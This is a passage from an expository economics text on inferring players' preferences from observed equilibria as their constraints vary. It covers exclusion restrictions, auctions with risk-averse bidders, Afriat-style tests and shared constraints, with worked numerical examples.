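A later version of the paper by Malhotra and colleagues, *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022), is about what an observer can know after finitely many purchases. Suppose a consumer buys $(1, 1)$ when both prices are 1 and the budget is 2, and $(1.4, 0.5)$ when the prices are 5 and 14 and the budget is 14. Together, these purchases show that the consumer prefers $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0.25)$. The first purchase alone doesn't show this, because $(2, 0.25)$ would have cost 2.25, which was over budget. But $(1.4, 0.5)$ would have cost only 1.9,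 so the consumer prefers $(1, 1)$ to $(1.4, 0.5)$. On the second occasion $(2, 0.25)$ would have cost 13.5, so the consumer prefers $(1.4, 0.5)$ to $(2, 0.25)$.

Kübler and colleagues prove that for smooth preferences, such a chain eventually appears for any two bundles between which the consumer isn't indifferent. The prices can come in any order, as long as the purchases end up arbitrarily close to every bundle in the region of interest. But no fixed number of observations is enough for every pair. If the consumer ranks bundles by $ab$, then $(1, 1)$ is slightly better than $(3, 0.3)$, and a chain between them needs at least 13 purchases even at the most helpful prices. Predicting purchases is easier, because for any closed and bounded range of positive prices and any margin of error, some finite number of observations is enough to predict, within that margin, what the consumer would buy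 throughout the range. The observer can calculate the margin the data have already reached.

These results build on a 1978 paper in which Mas-Colell showed that estimated preferences converge to the true ones as the purchases fill the space. According to *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), Forges and Minelli extended that result to nonlinear budget sets, which matters for games because their constraints are often curved.

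Much here depends on the assumption that more is better. Chambers and colleagues consider a person who prefers larger numbers and answers questions about pairs of numbers strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of answers, there is still a continuous ranking that agrees with all of them and puts 0 above 1. If the observer knows that larger numbers are better, the problem disappears. A firm sending lorries over a bridge doesn't always want to send more, so an observer of a game can't simply assume this.

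Recovering a ranking is also easier than recovering a utility function. The functions $ab$, $(ab)^2$, $(ab)^3$, … all rank bundles the same way, so a program that moved to the next one after each observation would have the right ranking but never settle on a utility function. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that this problem can arise even when theory allows only one utility function of the required form. For choices between bets that pay money, it proves that an observer who can recover the ranking can also recover the parts of the utility that economists care about, such as beliefs and attitudes to risk, provided the person always prefers more money.

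A player whose opponents' actions stay fixed is in the same position as these consumers. Under the same assumptions, the observer can recover how the player ranks their own actions, given what the opponents are doing. If the opponents act differently, the player may have a different ranking, which the observer has to recover separately.

### Changing the size or the slope of a constraint

Some changes to the constraints are much more informative than others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer a single agent's attitude to risk from its behaviour. They find that many attitudes can fit the agent's behaviour in one environment but predict it wrongly in another, and that observing the agent in several environments can narrow them down. A new environment helps only if the attitudes that still fit imply different behaviour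 there.

One player has utility $\ln a + \ln b$. Another has utility $\min(a, b)$ and wants the goods only in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. When both prices are 1, each player spends half the budget on each good. Raising the budget from 2 to 200 moves the budget line outwards without changing its slope, and the two players still choose the same bundle as each other. When the prices of $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 1 and the budget is 12, the first player buys 3 units of $a$ and 6 of $b$, while the second buys 4 of each.

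At equal prices, a player with utility $\ln a + \ln b$ and a player with utility $\min(a, b)$ both choose $a = b$, whatever their budget. The observer can tell from these choices that a budget line of slope $-1$ touches each player's indifference curves where $a = b$, but not how the curves are shaped elsewhere. The first player's curves bend gently, while the second's have a right-angled corner. To learn the shape of the curves away from $a = b$, the observer has to change the relative prices, and so the slope of the budget line.

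Changing only the size can be enough if the observer knows more about the form of the utility. Washburn and Simons (2026), in *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps*, study a problem in which a quantity $u$ splits into $v$ and $u - v$ so as to minimise $r\Psi(v) + \Psi(u - v)$. The same unknown function $\Psi$, which is symmetric around zero and strictly convex, gives the cost of both parts. If $r = 1$, the best split is always half and half, so $\Psi$ could be any such function. If $r = 2$, the marginal cost $g = \Psi'$ satisfies

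$$g(u - v) = 2\,g(v).$$

Each observation then pairs an amount with a smaller one at which the marginal cost is half as great. Starting from any amount, the observer can find the amounts at which the marginal cost is a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its starting value. These amounts shrink towards zero, where marginal cost is nearly proportional to the amount. Working back up from there gives $g$ at the starting amount, apart from its scale. Washburn and Simons prove that this works for any fixed $r$ other than 1, even if the observer doesn't know $r$. The method requires both parts to have the same cost function, which would rarely be true of a player choosing between two different goods.

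### Whose constraint has to change

If a player's preferences depend on what others do, changing that player's own constraint may reveal nothing about the dependence. Suppose player 1 chooses $a_1$ and $b_1$ to maximise

$$(\alpha + \gamma a_2)\ln a_1 + \ln b_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_1 a_1 + b_1 \le 1,$$

and player 2 maximises $\ln a_2 + \ln b_2$ subject to $p_2 a_2 + b_2 \le 1$. The number $\gamma$ measures how much more player 1 wants the first good when player 2 has more of it. If the good is a messaging service, for example, player 1 may find it more useful when player 2 uses it a lot.

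Player 2 spends half the budget on each good, so $a_2 = 1/(2p_2)$. Writing $w = \alpha + \gamma a_2$, player 1 spends the share $w/(1+w)$ on the first good. When $p_2 = \tfrac14$, player 2 buys 2 units. If player 1 spends half the budget on the first good, then $w = 1$ and

$$\alpha + 2\gamma = 1.$$

Many pairs $(\alpha, \gamma)$ satisfy this equation. Player 1 may be partly influenced by player 2 ($\alpha = \tfrac12$, $\gamma = \tfrac14$), ignore player 2 ($\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0$), or want the good only because player 2 has it ($\alpha = 0$, $\gamma = \tfrac12$).

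Changing $p_1$ can't separate these cases. It turns player 1's budget line, but the share $w/(1+w)$ doesn't depend on $p_1$, so player 1 spends half on the first good at every price in all three cases. Now let $p_2$ fall to $\tfrac18$, so that player 2 buys 4 units. Player 1's share should rise to 0.6 in the first case, stay at 0.5 in the second and rise to about 0.67 in the third:

| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Player 1's share when $p_2 = \tfrac14$ | Player 1's share when $p_2 = \tfrac18$ |
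|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ¼ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | ½ | 0.5 | 0.67 |

If the observer sees a share of 0.6, then $\alpha + 4\gamma = 1.5$. Together with the first equation, this gives $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $\gamma = \tfrac14$, provided $\alpha$ doesn't change with $p_2$.

Changing player 1's own price shows how player 1 ranks bundles when player 2 buys a given amount, and changing player 2's price shows how that ranking varies with the amount player 2 buys. Without the formula $\alpha + \gamma a_2$, we would know from the two observations only that $w$ is 1 when $a_2 = 2$ and 1.5 when $a_2 = 4$. We can test the formula with a third price. At $p_2 = \tfrac1{12}$ player 2 buys 6 units, and the formula predicts that player 1 will spend two thirds of the budget on the first good.

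In this example each player has their own price, but buyers in a market usually pay the same one. If the common price falls from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac18$, player 1's share still rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but this could also be because player 1 ignores player 2 and spends more on the good when it is cheaper. Trying more prices wouldn't rule this out. Each time the price falls, player 1's new budget set contains the old one, and any bundle on the new budget line that includes some of the first good was previously too expensive. Player 1's choices therefore can't contradict one another, and some utility function that doesn't depend on what player 2 does fits them all.

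Simmons and Randon (2003), in *Comparative Statics with Consumption Externalities*, avoid this problem by using incomes, which differ between people even when prices don't. In the example, doubling player 2's income raises $a_2$ from 2 to 4 and leaves player 1's budget unchanged. If player 1's share rises to 0.6, the price can't be the reason. With three people, the incomes of the other two must change their purchases independently. If Ben and Cleo always bought equal amounts, we couldn't tell which of them Ana was responding to.

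### When players respond to each other

From player 1's point of view, player 2's action is an outside condition that the observer can see, like the outdoor temperature in an example from *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015). In that example, a homeowner sets the air conditioning each day. The observer knows the temperature, which varies, and has to infer the homeowner's trade-off between comfort and energy use, which stays fixed. Unlike the weather, though, player 2 may respond to what player 1 does.

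Suppose player 2 now has the same kind of preferences as player 1, so both maximise $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times \text{the other's amount})\ln a + \ln b$. With $p_1 = p_2 = \tfrac14$, each buys 2 units of the first good in equilibrium and spends half the budget on it. To see how player 1 responds to the good's price, the observer halves $p_1$ to $\tfrac18$. If player 2 still bought 2 units, player 1 would buy 4 and still spend half the budget on the good. But player 2 wants more of the good when player 1 has more, and this makes player 1 want more again. In the new equilibrium, $a_1 \approx 4.2$ and $a_2 \approx 2.4$, and player 1 spends about 53 per cent of the budget on the good. Anyone who assumed that player 2's purchases didn't matter would wrongly conclude that player 1 spends a larger share on the good when it is cheaper, although for any fixed $a_2$ that share doesn't depend on the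 price.

To keep $a_2$ at 2, the observer has to raise $p_2$ from 0.25 to 0.3 while halving $p_1$. Player 1 then buys exactly 4 units. The observer can't calculate the right $p_2$ in advance without knowing player 2's preferences, but can try many pairs of prices and compare the observations in which player 2 bought the same amount. With more players, all their constraints may have to change together to keep everyone except player 1 from changing their actions.

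It is easier to find out how player 1 responds to player 2. If only $p_2$ changes, player 1's best response to each possible $a_2$ stays the same, so the new equilibrium must lie on the same best-response curve as the old one. Suppose $p_1$ stays at $\tfrac14$ and $p_2$ falls to $\tfrac18$. Now $a_2 \approx 4.2$ and player 1's share is about 61 per cent, which means that $w$ has risen from 1 to 1.55. Dividing the rise of 0.55 by the extra 2.2 units that player 2 buys gives $\gamma = \tfrac14$, even though each player has been responding to the other. Simmons and Randon derive the general version for small changes in income:

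$$\frac{\partial a_1/\partial m_2}{\partial a_2/\partial m_2} = \text{change in player 1's best response per unit of } a_2,$$

where $m_2$ is player 2's income and both effects on the left are the ones observed in equilibrium.

They also show that feedback can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose each player would buy 1.5 more units for each extra unit the other buys, and a rise in income would lead player 1 to buy 1 more unit if player 2 did nothing. Both responses can hold only if player 1 buys 0.8 fewer units and player 2 buys 1.2 fewer. An observer who treated player 1 as a lone consumer would think that people buy less of this good as they get richer. Such cases are probably rare, because players who adjusted to each other step by step would move away from an equilibrium like this.

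As in the tests of equilibrium, a player's choices restrict one another only when the other players' actions are the same. *Interdependent Preferences, Potential Games and Household Consumption* (Deb, 2008) proves this for players with budgets. So a chain of purchases like the one from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 0.25)$ is valid only if the other players did the same thing throughout. If their actions never repeat, no such chain exists, however many observations there are. To combine observations in which the others acted slightly differently, the observer has to assume a limit on how quickly the player's preferences change with the others' actions.

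### How much variation full recovery needs

An observer can recover a player's ranking of their own actions throughout a region if the observed equilibria come arbitrarily close to every joint action in it and the player has one active constraint each time. If the direction of the player's gradient varies continuously, the observer can fill in the gaps between observations. For each fixed combination of the others' actions, the directions give the player's indifference curves if the Lipschitz condition holds and the player's own actions in the region form a connected set without holes. If the observations fall into two separate patches, the observer can't follow an indifference curve from one to the other.

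Counting dimensions shows whether a set of constraints can provide this coverage. If $n$ players each buy $L$ goods, a joint action consists of $nL$ amounts. When each player has a budget of 1 and their own $L$ prices, the observer can also change $nL$ numbers, which can be enough. In a market there are only $L$ common prices and $n$ incomes, and multiplying them all by the same factor does not change what the players can buy, so the observer can vary only $L + n - 1$ numbers independently. The equilibria therefore have at most $L + n - 1$ dimensions, which is $(n-1)(L-1)$ fewer than full coverage requires. For two players and two goods, that is at most three dimensions out of four.

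The dimension is missing because, at common prices, both players' indifference curves must have the same slope in equilibrium, so we never see a joint action at which the slopes differ. If player 2 has smooth preferences and ignores player 1, keeping player 2's bundle fixed also fixes the price ratio. The observer can then change only the size of player 1's budget, which is the kind of change that failed to distinguish $\ln a + \ln b$ from $\min(a, b)$.

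Assumptions about how the players affect one another can make up for this. In the simplest case that Simmons and Randon study, the only part of the other player's purchases that a player cares about is the amount of the first good. The observer then must hold one amount fixed instead of two, and can do so by adjusting player 2's income as prices vary.

The range of the variation matters as well as the number of dimensions. Kübler and colleagues show that if people don't care about one another's purchases, an observer who sees only prices, individual incomes and total purchases can often recover each person's preferences. The method can fail if incomes vary only within narrow limits. Suppose two people both have utility $\ln a + \ln b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts they buy of two goods. If their utilities were $\ln(a+1) + \ln b$ and $\ln(a-1) + \ln b$ instead, the first person would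 buy half a unit less of the first good and the second person half a unit more. Their purchases of the second good would also shift by equal and opposite amounts, so the totals would be the same at all prices and incomes where both people buy both goods. If the first person's income fell far enough, that person would stop buying the first good, and the totals would differ.

Observed choices can sometimes reveal preferences across a region without filling it. A player with utility $\min(a, b)$ chooses equal amounts at all prices, so every choice lies on the diagonal. When the second good is almost free, the player buys $(1.01, 1.01)$ although $(1, 2)$ would cost less, so $(1, 2)$ must be worse than $(1.01, 1.01)$. If more is never worse, $(1, 2)$ is also at least as good as $(1, 1)$. Extreme prices can therefore reveal the shape of the indifference curve's corner.

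### What the constraints leave hidden

When no constraint binds, the player's gradient is zero and has no direction. Suppose a firm would ideally send 1,000 lorries over each of two bridges, and its utility, in thousands of lorries, is

$$-(x_1 - 1)^2 - k(x_2 - 1)^2.$$

If the bridges have room, the firm sends 1,000 over each, whatever the value of $k$. The observer learns the ideal numbers but not how much the firm would mind missing each one. If a permit limits the total to 1,000, the firm sends 500 over each bridge when $k = 1$, but 200 over the first and 800 over the second when $k = 4$.

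An observer learns nothing about excess traffic from limits of this kind, because the firm never sends more than its ideal number over either bridge. To find out how the firm weighs excess on one bridge against the other, the observer would need a constraint that forces it above its ideal numbers, such as a contract that requires at least 3,000 lorries in total. If the same formula applies to excess traffic, the firm would send 1,500 over each bridge when $k = 1$, and 1,800 and 1,200 when $k = 4$.

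An observer can't learn how the player ranks other actions because the player never chooses them from a linear budget. When prices differ, players with utilities $a + b$, $a^2 + b^2$ and $\max(a, b)$ all spend everything on the cheaper good, so they make the same choices at every budget and every unequal price ratio. However, the first player prefers $(1, 1)$ to $(1.5, 0)$, while the other two prefer $(1.5, 0)$. An observer could discover this difference by offering only those two bundles, but not by changing the prices.

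## What must stay the same while the constraints change?

To learn from a change in constraints, the observer compares the players' behaviour before and after it and attributes the difference to the constraints. This works only if nothing else that affects the players' choices changed at the same time, or if the observer knows what did. The observer must also know what the constraints were, and should reach the same conclusions whichever of several equivalent formulas is used to describe those constraints.

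### Utilities that move with the constraints

In the messaging example, player 1's weight on the first good, $\alpha + \gamma a_2$, rose from 1 to 1.5 when player 2's price fell and player 2 bought 4 units instead of 2, which gave $\gamma = \tfrac14$. But $\gamma = 0$ also fits both observations if $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 1.5. Player 1 would then like the good more for some other reason and would not care how much player 2 buys.

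If $\alpha$ rose by an amount $d$ between the observations, the two equations give

$$\gamma = \frac{0.5 - d}{2}.$$

With $d = 1$, for instance, $\gamma$ is $-\tfrac14$, and player 1 wants less of the good when player 2 has more. An observer who knows nothing about $d$ therefore can't even tell the sign of $\gamma$. One who is confident that $\alpha$ moved by at most 0.1 in either direction can still place $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.3. If utilities could change without limit between observations, each observation would be a separate inverse problem, and having many would be no better than having one.

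Constraints often change for reasons that also affect utilities. Snow that closes one road also slows traffic on the others, so drivers who change their route may be responding to the snow as well as the closure. Restoring the old constraints is a partial check. If player 2's price goes back up and player 1's share returns to 0.5, player 1 hasn't permanently changed their mind about the good. But the provider may advertise whenever it cuts the price, in which case player 1's interest would rise and fall with player 2's price. The observer can rule this out by setting prices at random, so that they are unrelated to advertising or anything else. Random prices don't help if player 1 reacts to the price itself, say by resenting that player 2 pays less.

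### Exclusion restrictions

The assumption that player 2's price has no direct effect on player 1's utility is an exclusion restriction. In general, under an exclusion restriction, a variable affects one player's payoff or constraints, and affects the other players only through what that player does.

Econometricians use such restrictions in models of firms deciding whether to enter a market. Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, sets the profit from staying out to zero and writes firm $i$'s profit from entering as

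$$\pi_i(X, Z_i) + \delta_i(X, Z_i)\cdot[\text{rival enters}] + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the rival enters and 0 otherwise. Here $X$ describes the market, $Z_i$ describes firm $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a part of the profit that the observer can't see. The exclusion restriction is that the rival's $Z_j$ doesn't appear in the formula. If the rival's costs rise and it enters fewer markets, any change in firm 1's behaviour must then be a response to the rival's absence, and it reveals $\delta_1$, the effect of competition.

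Jeong calls this a mild assumption and gives costs, technology and product quality as examples of $Z_i$. Costs are a good example, as long as the firms don't buy from the same suppliers. Product quality is more doubtful, because a rival with a better product takes more customers, which changes firm 1's profit even if the rival would have entered anyway.

The part of profit that the observer can't see raises a similar problem. Kline (2016), in *The empirical content of games with bounded regressors*, requires at least one variable specific to each firm and assumes that the unseen parts of profit are statistically independent of everything the observer can see. This assumption fails if airlines tend to have low costs at their home airports and are also unusually popular there. An observer who sees the costs but not the popularity will then overestimate how much low costs encourage entry.

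How the players choose among several equilibria may change with the constraints too. Suppose two firms would each make a profit alone but a loss together. Either could then enter alone in equilibrium, and how often each does so depends on something other than profits. Kline avoids having to assume anything about this by using two outcomes that never compete with other equilibria. If rivals can only reduce a firm's profit, nobody enters exactly when every firm would lose money even on its own. Everybody enters exactly when every firm makes money despite all the others. (This ignores ties.)

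These two outcomes are enough to measure the effect of competition. Suppose there are two firms, and let $c_i$ be the part of firm $i$'s cost of entry that the observer can calculate. How the probability that nobody enters changes as $c_1$ and $c_2$ change together gives the probability density of the unseen parts of profit. Kline assumes that this density has a single highest peak. When the density is calculated from markets nobody enters, the peak lies where each $c_i$ equals firm $i$'s typical profit without a rival, before subtracting $c_i$. When it is calculated from markets both firms enter, the peak lies where each $c_i$ equals that profit with a rival. The difference in $c_i$ between the two peaks is the profit firm $i$ loses to competition. Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't need a variable to take values so extreme that a firm is practically certain to enter or stay out. But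 it does need the density to be the same at every level of cost, which is why independence matters.

What the players know can also vary between observations. In most entry models, firms know their own profits exactly, whereas in Jeong's model they decide how much to spend on learning about them. Applied to US airlines, the model suggests that low-cost carriers acquire less precise information than other airlines. Someone who assumed that all airlines were equally well informed could mistake a difference in knowledge for a difference in profits.

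### Bidders and risk

In 2009, Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong published a well-known use of an exclusion restriction in first-price auctions, where bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A bidder who dislikes risk bids closer to what the item is worth to them, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. The observer sees only the bids, so a high bid may mean that the bidder values the item highly or that they dislike risk.

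Suppose a bidder's utility from winning with a profit of $w$ is $w^c$. The bidder is indifferent to risk if $c = 1$ and dislikes it if $c$ is smaller. If each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $a$, independently of the others, then in equilibrium with $I$ bidders each bids the fraction $(I-1)/(I-1+c)$ of their value. The bids are then spread evenly between 0 and a highest bid:

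| Attitude to risk | Highest value | Highest bid, two bidders | Highest bid, three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| indifferent ($c = 1$) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| averse ($c = \tfrac12$) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| averse ($c = \tfrac12$) | 0.75 with two bidders, 0.83 with three | 0.5 | 0.67 |

We can't distinguish any of these cases using only auctions with two bidders. Adding a third bidder separates the first two rows, provided the distribution of values stays the same. If more valuable items attract more bidders, as in the last row, risk-averse bidders can produce exactly the same bids as risk-neutral bidders.

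Guerre and colleagues showed that with this exclusion restriction, the observer can work out the utility function without a formula such as $w^c$. When a bidder bids $b$, the first-order condition is

$$\frac{U(w)}{U'(w)} = \frac{G(b)}{(I-1)\,G'(b)} = R, \qquad w = v - b,$$

where $v$ is the bidder's value and $G(b)$ is the probability that a given rival bids less than $b$. The observer can calculate $R$ from the bids. The profit $w$ is an unknown increasing function of $R$, and it is zero when $R$ is zero.

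In the first row of the table, the bidder with the highest value bids 0.5 against one rival, where $R = 0.5$, and 0.67 against two, where $R = 0.33$. The bidder's value is the same in both auctions, so the profit at $R = 0.5$ must exceed the profit at $R = 0.33$ by 0.17. The bidder two thirds of the way up the distribution bids 0.33 against one rival and 0.44 against two, so the profit at $R = 0.33$ exceeds the profit at $R = 0.22$ by 0.11. If we continue down to zero, the differences add up to 0.5, so the profit at $R = 0.5$ is 0.5. Repeating this from other starting points gives $w = R$ throughout, which holds only for a bidder who is indifferent to risk. Washburn and Simons's method for finding marginal costs also works down to zero in steps. Each step here depends on the bidder having the same value in both auctions.

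### Different formulas for the same constraint

Many constraint functions describe the same feasible set. In the bridge example, the condition $x_1 + x_2 - 1 \le 0$ allows the same traffic as $1000\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \le 0$. At the 600–400 split, the firms' multipliers are 0.8 and 0.2 with the first formula, and 0.0008 and 0.0002 with the second. We therefore can't interpret the size of a multiplier without knowing which formula it belongs to.

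The direction of the utility's gradient doesn't have this problem. Suppose we replace $g$ with $h(g)$, where $h$ is increasing and $h(0) = 0$. At an active constraint,

$$\nabla h(g) = h'(0)\,\nabla g.$$

If $h'(0)$ is positive, the new gradient points the same way as the old one and the multiplier is divided by $h'(0)$, so the observer reaches the same conclusion about the player's preferences. Cubing the constraint function is a mistake because, although $(x_1 + x_2 - 1)^3 \le 0$ allows the same traffic, the gradient of its left-hand side is zero when the bridge is full. The KKT conditions would then require the firms' utilities to have zero gradient too, so a firm that wanted to send more would seem not to be in equilibrium.

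Forges and Minelli's extension of Afriat's theorem avoids even this difficulty. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) restate it for one decision-maker, and it applies equally to a player whose opponents' actions stay fixed. In each observation $t$, the player chooses non-negative amounts $x^t$ subject to $g^t(x) \le 0$. The function $g^t$ is continuous and never falls as the amounts grow, every bundle has bundles arbitrarily close to it with a higher $g^t$, the feasible set is closed and bounded, and the player uses the whole limit, so that $g^t(x^t) = 0$. The following are then equivalent:

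- A continuous utility function that never falls as the amounts grow accounts for all the choices, and always has something better nearby.
- Whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from $x^s$ to $x^t$, $g^t(x^s) \ge 0$. In a chain, each choice is followed by one that was also feasible when the player made it.
- There are numbers $v^t$ and $\lambda^t > 0$ such that $v^s \le v^t + \lambda^t g^t(x^s)$ for all $s$ and $t$.

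The second condition uses only the signs of the constraint functions. For each pair of observations, the observer needs to know whether the choice in one lay inside, on or outside the limit in the other. Any formula that describes the same limit and meets the theorem's conditions, including the cubed one, gives the same answers. Changing the formula may change the numbers in the third condition, but not whether a solution exists.

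In the third condition, $g^t(x^s)$ replaces the term $p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ in Afriat's inequalities, and the constructed utility is again the smallest of the expressions $v^t + \lambda^t g^t(x)$. Choices under curved constraints can show that a utility isn't concave, unlike purchases on linear budgets. Suppose a player faces the limit $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$ twice, and chooses $(1, 0)$ once and $(0, 1)$ the other time. These choices pass the test and fit the utility $a^2 + b^2$. But if the utility were concave, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ would be at least as good as either choice, and if more is better, $(0.7, 0.7)$, which is also feasible, would be better still. So choices under a curved constraint can distinguish a player with utility $a^2 + b^2$ from one with utility $a + b$, which choices on linear budgets could not do.

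Measures of how badly data fail the test do depend on how we write the budget constraint. If we limit the square of the cost to 1, rather than the cost itself, the buyer who always chose the more expensive good can afford the same bundles, but that buyer's Afriat index falls from 0.65 to 0.42.

### Averages over mixed strategies

The verdict itself can depend on the formula when a test averages constraint functions over a mixed strategy. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, propose such a test. They consider a designer who sets the rules of a game, sees the players' mixed strategies under several different limits, and wants to know whether those strategies could maximise the sum of the players' utilities. Their theorem states that this is possible if and only if, for each player $i$, there are numbers $v_i^t$ and $\lambda_i^t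 > 0$ such that

$$v_i^s \;\le\; v_i^t + \lambda_i^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[g_i^t(x_i^s)\big] \qquad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t,$$

where the average is over the actions that player $i$ used in observation $s$.

As an example of averaging, suppose a player has a budget of 1. At prices of 1 and ½, the player buys $(0.9, 0.2)$. At prices of ½ and 1, the player tosses a coin between $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each of which uses the whole budget. At the first prices, these two bundles would have cost 2 and 0.5, so $g$ (the cost minus the budget) is $+1$ for one and $-0.5$ for the other. The average is $+0.25$, so the second choice was not affordable on average in the first observation, and the data pass the test.

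The same budget can be written so that overspending counts at only a quarter of its size. This doesn't change what the player can afford, but the two values become $+0.25$ and $-0.5$, which average $-0.125$. Each choice now seems to have been affordable, with money left over, when the player made the other, so the data fail the test.

The second verdict is correct. The player could have afforded $(0, 1)$ in the first observation with money to spare, so $(0.9, 0.2)$ must be better than $(0, 1)$ if more is better. In the second observation, $(0.9, 0.2)$ would have cost only 0.65, so $(0, 1)$ must be better than $(0.9, 0.2)$. No increasing utility function fits both observations. A safer test treats each action the player uses with positive probability as a separate observation, since each must be a best response, and then applies Forges and Minelli's condition. That test uses only signs, so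 its result doesn't depend on which formula the observer chooses.

Snow and Krishnamurthy place several conditions on the constraint functions, and these rule out the example:

- Each player has their own constraint function, which depends only on that player's action. Actions are lists of non-negative numbers.
- The function is concave and increases with each number in the list.
- Each player has a direction in which the limit can move by any distance, such that the player's constraint function takes a single value all along the moved limit.
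- For their result on finding good rules, the function must also be three times continuously differentiable. To show that equilibria exist, they rely on convex feasible sets.

The constraint functions may also depend on the mechanism, meaning the rules that turn actions into outcomes. The players' utilities from their actions may depend on it too, because the same action can lead to a different outcome under different rules. The utilities therefore have to stay the same only while the limits vary under one set of rules.

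To meet the condition on directions, Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest choosing one basic constraint function per player, drawing a random number for each observation, and moving every player's limit by that number times the player's direction. Each constraint function is then constant along the player's limit in every other observation. Players whose utilities increase with their actions always use their whole limit, so all the actions a player mixes over in one observation give the same value of $g$ in any other, and the average equals that value. A nonlinear rescaling can't change the sign of that average, so it can't change the verdict.

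However, under the same procedure, players who use their whole limits pass the test whatever the rules of the game. The limits the procedure produces for a player never cross, so of any two feasible sets, one contains the other. Choices that use the whole limit then can't contradict one another, as when only player 1's price changed in the messaging example. For instance, if two goods always cost 1 each and only the budget varies, the utility $a + b$ fits any way of spending the whole budget.

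The theorem still fails when the limits have different slopes, because play can then be socially optimal without satisfying the inequalities. Linear budgets meet the condition on directions as Snow and Krishnamurthy word it, since moving a budget line gives a parallel line. In the shared larder from the discussion of Deb's theorem, player 1 mainly bought the more expensive good. If both players have the utility $\hat V$, their purchases maximise the sum of their utilities, but player 1's purchases alone fail the inequalities.

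A player who leaves part of the limit unused makes the inequalities unsolvable, because for $s = t$ they require the average of $g_i^t$ to be at least zero. Snow and Krishnamurthy define a Pareto gap, the smallest amount that must be added to every average to make the inequalities solvable, and propose adjusting the rules to reduce it. The gap is at least as large as every player's average unused amount, and doubling all the constraint functions doubles it. A designer comparing the gap under two sets of rules should therefore check that the constraint functions have the same units under both.

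In one of their simulations, four firms share radio spectrum and each spreads its choices smoothly over 25 levels of transmission power, so the argument about players who always use the whole limit doesn't apply. Over 1,000 adjustments of the pricing rule, the gap fell and the firms' total utility rose. These results are encouraging for the method in that market, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

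### Constraints the observer doesn't know

Suppose a firm sends 1,000 lorries an hour over a bridge that can carry 1,200, and still sends 1,000 after the bridge is widened to carry 2,000. This could be because 1,000 is the firm's ideal number, or because its depot can load only 1,000 lorries an hour, in which case its ideal could be any number from 1,000 upwards. The two explanations predict the same response to any change in the bridge, but different responses to a bigger depot.

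A small toll would tell them apart. With the utility $-(x_1 - 1)^2$ and a toll of 0.1 per thousand lorries, a firm with an ideal of 1,000 would cut its traffic by 50 lorries. A firm with an ideal of 1,500 and a full depot wouldn't cut its traffic until the toll reached 1. A small change in incentives moves a player who is at their ideal, but not one whom a limit holds well below it.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the utilities and infers the constraints. In each observation, the decision-maker has a different utility function $u^t$ and a constraint of the form $g(x) \le \gamma^t$. Inequalities much like Afriat's determine whether any constraints of this form fit the choices and, if so, provide a function $g$. But the constraints remain unidentified. The constructed constraints all have the same shape and differ only in the threshold $\gamma^t$,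 even if the true constraints have different shapes. If the threshold is also the same every time, a constant $g$ that rules nothing out will fit.

An observer who knows none of the constraints learns nothing about the players' preferences, because any behaviour can be explained by assuming that the players had no alternative. If the observer knows some of the constraints, the rest can be treated as additional unknowns, but each unknown constraint that might be binding adds another multiplier, and so another way to explain a choice without reference to preferences.

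### Constraints that players share

Suppose two players share the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, and each always wants more for themselves. Every split that uses the whole capacity is then an equilibrium, whatever increasing utility functions the players have. An observer who sees a 60–40 split, or a hundred different splits, learns only that both players want more.

Many methods get further by assuming that the players have equal multipliers for the shared constraint. If the utilities are $w_1 \ln x_1$ and $w_2 \ln x_2$, the multipliers are $w_1/x_1$ and $w_2/x_2$. Setting them equal gives

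$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{x_1}{x_2},$$

so a 60–40 split now implies that player 1's weight is one and a half times player 2's. This conclusion comes entirely from the assumption. It compares the scales of the two players' utilities, which equilibrium data can't reveal. The assumption makes sense if the players buy their shares of the capacity at a common price and the observer measures their utilities in money, since each player's multiplier then equals that price. If the players just take what is available, there is no reason to expect it to hold.

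Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima (2011), in *Parametrized Variational Inequality Approaches to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints*, give an example that shows how much it can matter. Turned from costs into utilities, it is

$$u_1 = -x_1^2 + x_1 x_2 + \theta x_1, \qquad u_2 = -x_2^2 + \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 + 2x_2,$$

with $\theta = 1$, non-negative actions and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Every split that uses the whole capacity and gives player 1 at most two thirds is an equilibrium. When player 1 has a share $t$, the multipliers are $2 - 3t$ for player 1 and $2.5t$ for player 2. They are equal only when $t = 4/11$, or about 36 per cent.

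Suppose the players split the capacity 60–40, and an observer who knows everything except $\theta$ wants to estimate it. Without an assumption about the multipliers, the observer can conclude only that $\theta$ is at least 0.8, from the first-order condition. Player 2's multiplier is 1.5, so an observer who assumes equal multipliers would also use 1.5 for player 1 and conclude that $\theta = 2.3$. Player 1's true multiplier is 0.2, and the true $\theta$ is 1. If the capacity limit were then removed, the observer would predict that player 1 chooses 1.89, but player 1 would choose about 1.14.

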